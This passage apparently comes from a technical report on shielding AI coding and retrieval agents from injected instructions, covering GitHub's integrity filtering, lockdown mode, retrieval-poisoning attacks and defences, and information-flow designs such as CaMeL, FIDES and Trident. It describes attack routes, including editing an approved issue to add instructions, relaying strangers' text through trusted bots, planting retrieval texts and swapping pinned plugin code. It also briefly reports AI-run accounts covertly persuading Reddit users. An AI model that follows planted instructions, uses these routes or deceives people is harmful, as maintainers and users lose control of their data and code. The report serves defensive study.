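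People give AI accounts personal endorsements too. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Members award a "delta" to someone who succeeds, and they gave the accounts more than 100 without knowing that AI had written the arguments.

An infiltrator's main burden used to be the years of competent work needed to earn trust. If an agent can do that work, one attacker can build up hundreds of accounts at once and wait for any of them to gain access to something valuable. Scores that grow with activity will be the most vulnerable, including those that reward quality, because an AI's good bug fix is as likely to be kept as a person's.

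Endorsement by known people is more robust because their attention remains scarce, but it is evidence only about what they checked. GitHub labels an account a "contributor" to a project once the project has accepted one change from it. A maintainer who merges a spelling correction has checked the spelling but may know nothing about the person who submitted it. If the bug-sorting agent treats that label as a reason to believe the account's next security report, it relies on a judgement the maintainer never made. If a maintainer reads that report and marks it as confirmed, the agent has a much better reason to believe it, even if the account is new.

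## Can an agent's inputs be filtered by who wrote them?

GitHub already filters inputs by author in Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost demonstration. It assigns a trust level to every issue, comment, pull request and commit, and removes those below a chosen minimum before the model reads anything. GitHub calls this *integrity filtering*.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, presents integrity filtering as a supplement to filters that read the text. Integrity filtering judges an item by its author's relation to the project and whether a maintainer has endorsed it, regardless of its wording.

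### The levels and the rules for changing them

| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by the owner, members of the owner's organisation and invited collaborators; pull requests from a branch of the public repository itself; everything in a private repository; certain bots |
| Unapproved | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
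| None | Items by everyone else |
| Blocked | Items by accounts on the maintainers' blocked list |

The maintainers choose one of the first four levels as the minimum. If they choose "approved", the agent receives only approved and merged items. "Approved" is the default for public repositories. GitHub doesn't filter private repositories unless their maintainers set a minimum.

Someone who opens a pull request needs very little to reach the "unapproved" level. GitHub labels people "first-time contributor" when they have committed code somewhere on GitHub but never to this project. A stranger's first pull request can therefore reach this level before anyone on the project has accepted anything from them.

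Maintainers can also change the level of particular items. GitHub starts with the level in the table, b, and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", the level is none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is max(b, approved).
4. If the item has an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", the level is max(b, approved).
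5. Otherwise the level is b.

Taking the maximum ensures that an approval never lowers an item that is already merged.

An optional feature lets maintainers do the same with emoji. A thumbs-up or a heart raises an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to none. By default, only reactions from people at the approved level or above count, so fake accounts can't vote an issue up. If maintainers disagree, a thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up. The documentation is unclear on whether a thumbs-up can undo a refusal label, so a team that uses both should test it.

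The maintainers are like TrustRank's seeds, the pages a person has checked, but they pass trust only to the issues they approve. Approving a stranger's issue doesn't approve that stranger's next one, and the stranger can't vouch for anyone else.

### One issue on its way to the agent

Suppose the bug-sorting agent runs in this product with the default minimum, and a stranger reports that uploading a large image crashes the program. The report doesn't start the agent, because according to GitHub, only accounts with write access can start it by default. The agent starts on its usual morning schedule and requests the list of open issues.

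GitHub's MCP server returns the full list to a *gateway*, a separate program between the server and the agent. The gateway works out the level of each issue, removes the stranger's and passes on the rest. It logs the removal with the author's account name and the reason. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent can't go around the gateway, because only the gateway has the server's credentials. No wording can get the stranger's report past this check, because the model never receives it. But the agent isn't told that anything is missing, so it may tell the maintainers that there are no new bugs.

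| What happens next | Level of the issue | Does the agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another new account adds a thumbs-up | None | No |
| A maintainer reads the issue and adds an approval label | Approved | Yes |
| The stranger edits the text of the issue | Approved | Yes |
| A second maintainer adds a refusal label | None | No |
| The maintainers block the stranger's account | Blocked | No, whatever the minimum |

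The third row is a weakness because people can edit their own GitHub issues at any time, and the documentation mentions no rule that cancels an approval when the text changes. A stranger could file an honest report, wait for the approval label and then add instructions. GitHub could close this gap by tying each approval to the version that the maintainer read. Comments are safer in this respect because each has its own author and level. A label on the issue doesn't cover them, so the agent won't receive a comment that the stranger adds after the approval unless a maintainer endorses it separately.

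Text can also reach the agent before the gateway starts. A workflow may run setup commands that fetch data from GitHub, and a second filter checks what these return. This filter applies the minimum level but not the labels or the lists of trusted and blocked accounts, which are not available that early. If the maintainers block a collaborator's stolen account, its comments still rank as approved in the setup steps.

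Some workflows copy an issue straight into the prompt, as Cline's did with titles. For these, GitHub has recommended a cleaned copy in which links and mentions of other users are harmless. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) suggests passing only the issue's number and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. The second method is better here because integrity filtering covers such commands, so the text is checked like everything else.

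GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that the filter became generally available on 19 March. Two days later, GitHub fixed a flaw that had exempted public repositories from the minimum when a workflow logged in as a GitHub App, a kind of automated account.

### How a stranger's words can rank as a maintainer's

GitHub Next admits that the filter depends on the maintainers' good faith and security. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter treats every comment from that account as approved. The filter also can't prevent leaks from one repository to another, such as the one in the GitLost demonstration, because the product tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet block its movement.

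A broader problem is that the level depends on the account that posted an item, and that account may be passing on somebody else's words. A maintainer who pastes a customer's error log into a comment turns the customer's text into approved text. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating packages, is on the built-in list of trusted bots, and its pull requests usually quote the release notes of the package they update. Anyone who publishes a package the project uses can therefore write text that reaches the agent as approved.

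Private repositories have the same weakness on a larger scale, because everything in them counts as approved. If a company's support software files each customer's complaint as an issue in a private repository, any minimum below "merged" will let every complaint through.

An agent can also get a stranger's claims past the filter by restating them under its own account. Suppose one agent has a low minimum so that it can summarise strangers' reports, and it posts the summaries as comments. A repository's automated jobs normally post as github-actions, and GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, includes that account among the bots whose items rank as approved. A second agent that is supposed to read only approved text would then receive the stranger's claims in the first agent's words. Tenet's attack through Sentry's AI worked in much the same way.

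GitHub has some of what it needs to fix this. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* gives each workflow run an integrity level based on its policy, and defines provenance as data identifying the run that created an item. If the gateway ranked a bot's comment at the level of the run that wrote it, the summary would stay at the stranger's level.

### Agents whose job is to read newcomers' reports

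With the default minimum, the bug-sorting agent can sort only reports from people already part of the project, who probably need the least help with labels and missing details.

GitHub had this problem in its own repository for the product. GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026), an automated report from 1 April, counted 439 removals across 13 runs. Two agents that sort issues accounted for 315 of them, repeatedly requesting the same newcomers' issues and never receiving them. Two issues that came up in nearly every run were ordinary requests, one about a feature that didn't work properly and the other about assigning several agents to one task. Nothing in the report suggests that any removed item was an attack.

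Lowering the minimum to "unapproved" would have prevented only 97 of the 439 removals. The other 342 (78%) involved issues from people with no standing in the project, and the agents would still have missed them. According to the report, the "unapproved" tag means that someone reviewed the item and rejected it, but in GitHub's documentation it marks the work of contributors.

The report also warns that removals had risen by 52% in a day. That is weak evidence of a trend, because all 439 removals fell on two days. An earlier report by GitHub counted 1,543 removals in a week, 1,473 of them on 19 March, and attributed the spike to a busy day for issues. But GitHub also released the version that configures the filter automatically that day, which seems a likelier explanation.

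Maintainers could approve each report by hand. With 50 reports and comments a day, at a minute each, that would take 50 minutes, and a maintainer who has just read a report could set its severity in a few more seconds. The automated report suggests automatically approving issues that meet certain quality criteria. This would save time, but AI can produce any number of well-formed issues, and approval would no longer mean that a person had judged the content.

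GitHub's main answer is to use two kinds of agent. One kind sorts incoming issues. It accepts text with a low minimum level of trust, but can do little more than add labels and comments. The other kind changes code and receives only approved or merged text. After an agent finishes, separate software checks its proposed changes. This software rejects any kind of change that the workflow's author didn't permit, removes secrets, and enforces the author's limit on the number of changes, such as three pull requests per run.

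This division limits what a planted instruction can achieve, but GitHub's advice on the bug-sorting agent is inconsistent. Its guide to repository maintenance says the agent sees all incoming content, so that nothing is silently ignored, but then sets the minimum to "unapproved", which hides reports from people with no tie to the project. For workflows that sort issues or look for spam, GitHub advised turning off an older on/off setting. GitHub says its own moderation agent runs with a minimum of "none", so the filter removes nothing. Provided the bug-sorting agent can't do anything serious on its own, "none" seems the right minimum for it too, because it would then see everything, as the guide says it does.

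Maintainers also have to make sure that the sorting agent can't approve issues for the other agents. One GitHub Next example uses "triaged" as an approval label, which a sorting agent might well add to every issue it processes. A stranger's report would then reach the agents that change code without anyone having read it. The filter checks who added a reaction, but GitHub describes no such check for labels.

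By contrast, the minimum that GitHub Next recommends for code-reviewing agents, "merged", is too strict. Open pull requests haven't been merged, so the gateway would withhold what the agent is meant to review. If the minimum were "approved", the agent could review colleagues' pull requests but not those that outsiders submit from their own copies of the repository.

### Lockdown mode and the rules of other coding agents

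GitHub's MCP server, which works with any vendor's agent, has a simpler filter called *lockdown mode*, introduced in December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). When a user switches it on, the server returns content from a public repository only if the content's author can push code there. A request for a stranger's issue produces an error, and the server leaves strangers' comments out of its results. The announcement's list of affected tools doesn't include the tool that lists a project's issues, which the bug-sorting agent calls first each morning.

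The same release began removing invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. This is aimed at tricks like the one in Trail of Bits' translation request, and doesn't stop instructions written in plain view.

Requiring permission to push code is stricter than requiring approved status. Members of a large organisation count as approved in all its repositories, including those they can't change. An invited collaborator also counts as approved, but may have only the triage role, which GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* recommends for people who manage issues without write access.

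Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test on a public project to which the tester had no push access. With lockdown mode on, the tester could read neither of two issues, although an insider had probably written one of them. The server had to look up each author's permissions on GitHub before showing an issue, and GitHub did not give outsiders that information. The mode therefore failed safely, but it was useless for reading other people's projects, which is a large part of what coding agents do on GitHub.

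A different fault affected servers shared by several people. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), the server kept the first user's login and used it for everyone's lockdown checks, so an author's standing could depend on what the first user was allowed to look up.

Other coding agents mostly control who can start them. The table shows the defaults for four products that work on GitHub.

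| Product | Who can start it | Whose text it reads |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Accounts with write access | Items at or above the minimum level |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Accounts with write access | No comments from people without write access |
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | People with write access | Everyone's comments, unless the workflow lists accounts to include or exclude |
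| OpenAI's Codex action | Accounts with write access | Whatever the workflow gives it |

The second column offers little protection without the third. If a maintainer asks an agent to fix the bug in a stranger's issue, the maintainer starts the agent, but the stranger wrote most of what it reads. Copilot's rule in GitHub's documentation covers comments, and the same page warns that issues maintainers assign to the agent can contain hidden messages. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* leaves developers to clean issue text before they pass it to the agent.

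Exceptions can undo the rule about who starts the agent. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* lets developers admit named users without write access, and named bots. Anthropic's *Security* guide calls the first option risky and recommends it only for jobs with very few permissions, such as labelling issues. It also warns that the action doesn't check the permissions of the bots it admits. Since anyone can create a GitHub App, a workflow that admits all bots may let a stranger start the agent with a prompt of their choice.

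Google's equivalent for Gemini originally did not check who started it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* found that strangers could exploit one of Google's example workflows, which sorted issues on a schedule. Google has since fixed it. The fault was serious because developers copy official examples, and many will assume that the vendor has already considered the risk from strangers.

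### When nobody knows who wrote a document

GitHub can filter by author because it records which account posted each item. A search index often stores only a passage and its address. People who design retrieval defences therefore tend to count documents rather than authors, and assume that an attacker controls only a few of the documents a search returns.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker needs to plant only a few texts. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering questions from retrieved documents. For each target question, the attack added five texts to a database of millions. One part of each text resembled the question, so that the search would find it, and the other part supported a false answer. The models then available gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The planted texts made up at most about two in a million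 of those in the database, but the system retrieved only five passages per question, and the planted texts could fill most or all of those places.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each retrieved document, seeing only that document, and the system then combines the answers. A planted text can spoil the answer based on it, but it can't change how the model reads the other documents.

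The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose that with honest documents the leading answer would get n₁ votes and the next n₂, and that the attacker can replace up to k′ documents. Each replacement can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so the margin shrinks by at most two. The leading answer is therefore certain to win if

n₁ − n₂ > 2k′.

If ten documents split 7 to 2, the margin is 5, and two planted documents can't change the answer, but a third could by making the split 4 to 5. For answers of a sentence or more, RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them.

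The guarantee is mathematical and holds for any wording, including instructions. It covers only a small number of planted documents, and Xiang and colleagues mostly tested it with one planted document out of ten. Five planted texts like those in PoisonedRAG would defeat it. The method also needs a separate model call for each document, and it struggles when the answer combines facts from different documents.

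*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds information about how reliable each document is. A smaller model checks every pair of documents for contradictions, and the system then looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with the more reliable documents, and it can use search rank as the measure of reliability. Suppose a fault is attributed to the image library in documents 1 and 4, and to the network in documents 2 and 3. The system chooses the first pair because it includes the top search result. When a list is too long to compare every combination, the system draws random samples that favour reliable documents and combines the results.

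This defence also has a proof, which again assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of documents. That is reasonable when the documents come from independent people, but on the open web one person can publish five pages under five names (a Sybil attack). Accepting only one document per domain would make this more expensive, but a new domain costs only about ten dollars a year. Search ranking gives some protection because new domains seldom rank highly, but when an agent searches for an obscure error message, there may be no other pages to outrank.

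### Do models weigh the source themselves?

A person who finds two conflicting answers usually looks at where they come from. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested whether models do something similar. It gave them disputed questions and real web pages that argued for opposite answers, then altered the pages to see what made them more persuasive. How closely a page addressed the question mattered most. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find convincing, made little difference.

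That helps explain why PoisonedRAG worked, since its texts were written to match the question. It also suggests that a stranger's page about a specific error message will persuade a model more easily than the software maker's general manual.

Later models do give some weight to a claim's source when it is identified. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models with downloadable weights conflicting claims from named sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media. But repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. This is a serious weakness for an agent that reads a bug tracker, where one person can post the same claim several times, from one account or several.

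Zscaler's tests on the fake DeBank site were more encouraging, since no model was fooled when the real site was there for comparison. The difference may be that the real site makes it clear which one is official, whereas when a newspaper and a social media post disagree about a fact, the model has to decide how much weight to give each.

A model's judgement also depends on reliable source labels. The software that fetches a page has to supply the source's name separately from the text, and the model has to be able to tell that label from an imitation.

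### Lists of approved domains

Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers restrict an agent's web searches to a list of domains. Software outside the model enforces the list, so instructions on a page can't override it. If the list contains only a vendor's documentation site, and the vendor's staff write every page, a search about that vendor's product will return almost no text written by strangers.

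Many useful sites don't meet that condition, including Wikipedia, programmers' forums and GitHub's file hosting, where Trail of Bits put its script. A list can specify part of a site, such as one project's documentation, but the developer has to know how the site arranges its pages and who can write to each part.

Domains also change hands. Salesforce's list was for sending data out, but an expired domain on a list of sites to read would be just as dangerous, because the new owner could publish anything there and the agent would accept it. Developers need to review such a list regularly and remove domains the agent no longer uses.

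The larger drawback of filtering by author is that the agent can miss information it needs. When the bug-sorting agent looks up a rare crash, the only explanation on the web may be a comment that a stranger left on an unfamiliar blog. A developer who wants the agent to read that comment has to let in text from strangers and control what the agent does after reading it.

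## Can an agent read strangers' text without giving it control?

*Information flow control* lets an agent read strangers' text but limits what the agent can do afterwards. Software outside the model labels every piece of data, tracks the labels as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call. The check does not depend on the model detecting anything suspicious.

### How labels spread

An integrity label answers the question "what sources influenced this data?", in the words of *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), and a secrecy label answers "who may observe this data?" GitHub Next states the rules for reading and writing in terms of sets of tags. Let S(x) be the secrecy tags of x and I(x) its integrity tags. An agent a may read an item x only if

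S(x) ⊆ S(a) and I(a) ⊆ I(x),

and may write to a destination y only if

S(a) ⊆ S(y) and I(y) ⊆ I(a),

where ⊆ means that every tag on the left is also on the right. The conditions on I are Biba's strict policy in another notation. The conditions on S protect secrets. An agent that may read a private repository has that repository's secrecy tag, and a public comment doesn't, so the agent can't post one.

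An agent that has to read strangers' text needs labels that change as it works. These labels record whether each piece of data is trusted and who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how they combine. Data made from several sources is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If a summary draws on one file that Ana and Ben may read and another that Ben and Chloe may read, only Ben may read the summary. A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the software has to assume it depends on everything there. Once a stranger's report enters the context, all the agent's later output is therefore untrusted, as under Biba's low-water mark policy.

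Kolluri and colleagues use two rules to decide which tool calls to allow. Under *trusted action*, the agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Under *permitted flow*, it may send data only to people allowed to read it. A tool call that sends data out must satisfy at least one of these rules. With correct labels, the public comment in the GitLost demonstration would have failed both, because a stranger's issue prompted it and it exposed a private file to everyone.

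Suppose the maintainers of the bug-sorting agent let it do nothing after reading a stranger's report except set the report's severity to one of five values. If the report contains instructions to post a private file, the model may try to follow them, but the software will block the call. The stranger can influence only which of the five values the agent picks.

But the agent can no longer close duplicates or ask for missing details, which were part of its job. Also, if it reads all 50 of the day's reports and comments in one session, the first stranger's text stays in its context while it rates the other reports, and could get them all marked as trivial. The labels don't prevent this, because all the strangers' text is labelled untrusted. The maintainers would need to start a fresh session for each report.

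In 2023 Willison proposed using two models to recover some of the lost abilities. A *privileged* model plans the work and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools. The designs below differ mainly in what information the privileged model can receive from the quarantined one.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, fixes the whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a maintainer asks it to rate every new report. The privileged model receives only that request and writes a short program, which fetches the reports, has the quarantined model rate each one, and sets the labels. Ordinary software then runs the program. A report can affect its own rating but can't add a step. The software also tracks where each value came from and blocks any call that would put an untrusted value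 somewhere the policy forbids.

Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as provably enforcing both instruction integrity and the rules on where data may flow. In the tests that *Trident* reports, no attack on CaMeL succeeded. But with GPT-4.1 and no attacks, CaMeL completed only 42.3% of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, while an unprotected agent completed 82.5%.

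CaMeL does much worse when the plan depends on what the agent reads. If the maintainer asks it to confirm a fault by following the steps in the report, the privileged model can't write the program because it doesn't have the steps. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of such tasks, on which CaMeL with GPT-4.1 finished 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs the policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on the open-ended tasks of another benchmark, AgentDyn.

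### FIDES hides text until the agent needs it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that chooses each step as it goes. When a tool returns a stranger's report, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a fixed format, such as one of five severities. FIDES records the format in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a choice among five values even if it would refuse free text. If neither option is enough, the planner can read the report itself, but FIDES then marks the planner's context as untrusted and the policy blocks its consequential actions.

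Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policy checks were on, but hiding text in variables without those checks did not. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model.

These gains seem inconsistent with the figures in *Trident*, where FIDES completed 25.8% of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4.1, far fewer than an unprotected agent. This is probably because the basic agent faced the same checks as FIDES, while the unprotected agent faced none. Kolluri and colleagues object to comparisons with unprotected agents because, in practice, people make such agents ask for permission before doing anything consequential. They prefer to count how often an agent has to ask. Adding basic label checks cut these requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number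 of tasks completed.

Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and rules, so it can do everything else before reading untrusted text. This reduced requests by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a text, which makes it trusted. If an email lists ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. The planner then trusts everything in the email, including any extra chore the sender has hidden in text the user can't see.

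### Trident counts the bits

*Trident*, from November 2026, uses three models. A planner chooses the actions, and a data model reads untrusted text. A policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request and the administrator's general policy, before any model reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program, the *reference monitor*, checks everything the models produce.

The planner can learn about untrusted text only through questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A choice among k answers conveys log₂ k bits, which the monitor deducts from an *influence budget*, β. Free text, such as a drafted reply, stays sealed. The planner can send it somewhere if the rules allow, but can't read it. The monitor also charges for signals that an attacker could trigger, such as a failed query, against a *feedback budget*, σ. An attacker can then make the planner follow at most

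2^(β + σ)

different courses of action, if the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same. A computer has checked the proof.

Suppose the bug-sorting agent asks three questions about a report.

| Question | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is it? | 5 | 2.32 |
| Which of 30 open reports does it duplicate, if any? | 31 | 4.95 |
| Does a maintainer need to see it today? | 2 | 1 |

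The total is 8.28 bits, which allows 5 × 31 × 2 = 310 combinations of answers. No wording can get the agent to do something outside those 310. But one of them is to close a report of a serious security flaw as a duplicate of an old typo.

In the ReplanInject tests, a typical run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, and even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 courses of action. The budgets were too large to stop any run. *Trident* attributes its results instead to the sealing of text, the policies and the user's approval. The policies can be strict about particular values. In one example, an agent is paying a caterer's invoice, and a line planted in the email gives a new bank account. The policy accepts account numbers only from the company's own vendor records, so the payment to the new account fails.

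*Trident* compares the three designs on the same tasks. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the text that contains the attack also helps determine the plan. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-4.1 and the second for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded if the user approved everything |
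|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% / 86.6% | 20.2% / 58.9% | 68.1% / 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% / 46.4% | 9.8% / 8.8% | 0% / 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% / 38.1% | 5.1% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 0% |
| FIDES, asking for approval | 50.5% / 84.5% | 36.6% / 75.2% | 6.5% / 6.0% |
| Trident | 68.0% / 79.4% | 54.2% / 64.4% | 4.1% / 3.4% |

Trident's designers created ReplanInject, which suits a design that can revise its plan. Even so, FIDES with approvals did better than Trident on Sonnet 4.5. But in 90% of those FIDES runs, the planner read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that the user's approval was the only protection.

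If users had rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's call, no attack on ReplanInject would have succeeded against Trident or against FIDES with approvals. That assumption is optimistic, given how many developers in Anthropic's permission study approved a dangerous command. Trident showed users about one approval request per run, and only 6% to 9% of these requests showed the attacker's call. That share would be far lower in ordinary use, because attacks are rare.

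Trident leaves out the newest models because they already resist the attacks in such benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks on AgentDojo even without protection. For a project that uses a recent model, the main benefit of these designs is a guarantee that holds even if someone finds text that fools the model. They cost between $0.10 and $0.24 per run on ReplanInject, compared with at most $0.045 for an unprotected agent.

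### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows puts the barrier between the agent's decision and its effect. The agent can only propose changes. After it finishes, separate software checks the proposals and carries them out, a design GitHub calls *safe outputs*. The agent makes each proposal as a structured request, and a gateway saves it to a file. The job with write permission reads that file, so the agent never needs the job's credentials.

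GitHub's specification also restricts where the agent can comment. By default, a comment goes to the issue that triggered the run, and the agent can choose another only if the workflow's author allows any target. The bug-sorting agent runs on a schedule, so no issue triggers it, and its maintainers would have to allow any target. A stranger's report could then cause the agent to comment on someone else's report. Running the agent once for each new report would permit the stricter setting, but strangers could then start the agent, which GitHub prevents by default.

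The specification also covers the notes that agents keep between runs. GitHub stores these notes in a separate branch for each integrity level, and only runs at that level can write to the branch. An agent that reads strangers' reports therefore can't leave a false note that a more trusted agent would later rely on as its own.

Safe outputs limit the kind and number of actions an agent can take, but GitHub acknowledges that the agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within those limits. In the GitLost demonstration, the file leaked through an ordinary, permitted public comment.

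Checks on the values in a request can catch more. Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, which compares a payment's destination and amount with lists and limits that the operator sets. None of 48 prepared attempts to get around it succeeded, but those tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as an amount because comparing it with the payment limit didn't reject it. Fixed rules are more predictable than a model's judgement, but they can still contain errors like this one.

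### When the text has to decide the next step

Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed can't handle tasks in which the agent's next step has to come from what it reads. They also tested eight defences on five kinds of such tasks, using GPT-4o-mini.

The strictest defences almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call a tool the user hadn't asked for. They did little against three other attacks, in which the planted text changed a value the agent copied, invented a fact that a decision depended on, or distorted a calculation, so that the agent made a permitted call for a bad reason. The eight defences did not include CaMeL, FIDES or Trident, but FIDES and Trident let an untrusted answer affect the plan, so they face the same problem.

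Trident's completion rate depended heavily on the request. On the 18 ReplanInject tasks where the text decides which actions to take, it completed 22% to 41% of attacked runs, depending on the model. On the other 27 tasks, it completed 89.5% with Sonnet 4.5. *Trident* acknowledges that, for requests as open as "do what this email says", no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what the attacker wants.

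### Lies, lost work and wrong labels

A label records where a claim came from, but the claim may be false even if the agent follows every rule in handling it. CaMeL does not protect judgment integrity, as Qu and colleagues note. *Trident* has the same limit, and even a single bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it. Under every design in this section, the false comment that a security flaw is a duplicate could still mislead the bug-sorting agent.

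The rules also block many legitimate tasks, up to 30% of those on AgentDojo according to Kolluri and colleagues. Much of this loss comes from *label creep*, in which untrusted labels accumulate until the agent can hardly act. In a conventional program, a decision based on untrusted data affects a limited stretch of code, but an agent reconsiders its plan after every step, so anything it has read can affect all its later decisions.

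*Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce label creep by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call and dropping the labels of the rest. In a test on AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%, and an integrity policy that relied on its labels let no attack through. But it kept the labels in almost all, but not all, of the cases where the attack had influenced a call, and a wrongly dropped label removes the guarantee. Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry explicitly offers no such guarantee. It records where each value in a tool call came from, compares the pattern with earlier legitimate runs, and blocks unusual calls. It stopped 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. However, the agent itself reports the sources, so a hijacked agent could misreport them.

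All these guarantees depend on someone labelling the sources correctly. This is harder than it looks, because a stranger can influence even accurate data. *Trident* gives the example of a mailbox search. The mail server records the sender's address accurately, but the words in an email's body affect which email the search finds, and so whose address it returns. An administrator who labelled every sender's address as trusted would miss this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the question of how finely to label, since one tool result may mix text from many people. If the whole result gets a single label, one stranger's comment makes the entire thread untrusted, but labelling each comment requires software that can separate them reliably.

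Careful general policies may matter less than correct source labels. When generic policies replaced *Trident*'s hand-written ones, GPT-4.1 completed 52.5% of attacked runs, down from 54.2%, and the attack success rate with every request approved rose only from 4.1% to 5.8%.

### What a signature proves

A label is only as reliable as the evidence of where the data came from. Digital signatures can supply some of that evidence for code and files, much as DKIM does for email.

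The author's name on an ordinary commit can be anything. A programmer can also sign a commit with a private key, and GitHub marks it as verified if the signature matches a key registered to the account. The signature proves that someone with the key signed that exact change, but not that the signer was the key's owner or that the code is safe.

A package *attestation* is a signed statement about how a package came to be. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such statements, which give the source repository, the commit and the system that built the package. Sigstore is a free service that lets a build job sign an attestation without a long-lived key. The job proves its identity, for example as the release workflow of a particular GitHub repository, and gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. A public log records the signature, so anyone who watches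 the log would notice a forger using the service. The package registries npm and PyPI accept attestations.

An attestation could have exposed the false version of Cline's program, because a thief who publishes from another computer with a stolen token can't produce a valid one from Cline's release workflow. An installer that required a valid attestation would have refused the package. But if the attacker had instead planted files in the cache, as Khan described, and let the release job build them, the job would have signed an accurate statement that Cline's own workflow had built the package. To prevent this, SLSA's third build level requires that one build can't tamper with a cache that another uses. No level would have helped against Jia Tan, who had the authority to publish xz and could have obtained genuine attestations for a version with a backdoor.

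C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, does something similar for images, video, audio and documents. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record, called a *content credential*, of how it made or changed the file. If someone alters the file afterwards, the record no longer matches it. But anyone can remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot, so its absence proves little. A genuine photograph of a faked error message on a screen would also have a valid credential.

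In each case the signature identifies a person, device or build system, and the reader has to decide whether to believe that source. A stranger can sign a false bug report with a valid key. The signature would show that the same key signed last month's report, which is useful if that report was accurate.

### The pinned versions that agents didn't check

Plugins for coding agents show what happens when software collects this kind of evidence and doesn't check it. A marketplace can review one version of a plugin and *pin* it by recording that version's commit hash, a 40-character code calculated from its contents. The agent should then install exactly the code the reviewer approved, even if the plugin's owner later publishes something else.

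In September 2026 the security company AIR reported that four major agents didn't enforce pinned plugin versions: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked which version they had received. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, Git, the program that fetches the code, allows a branch name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and if both exist, it uses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch after the approved hash and fill it with other code. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but could then be made to switch to another branch.

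According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so even a plugin that had been harmless for months could change. Its owner could then run commands on users' machines without the users doing anything. An attacker would first need control of the plugin's repository, but AIR had earlier reported that 925 skills were hijacked through their repositories.

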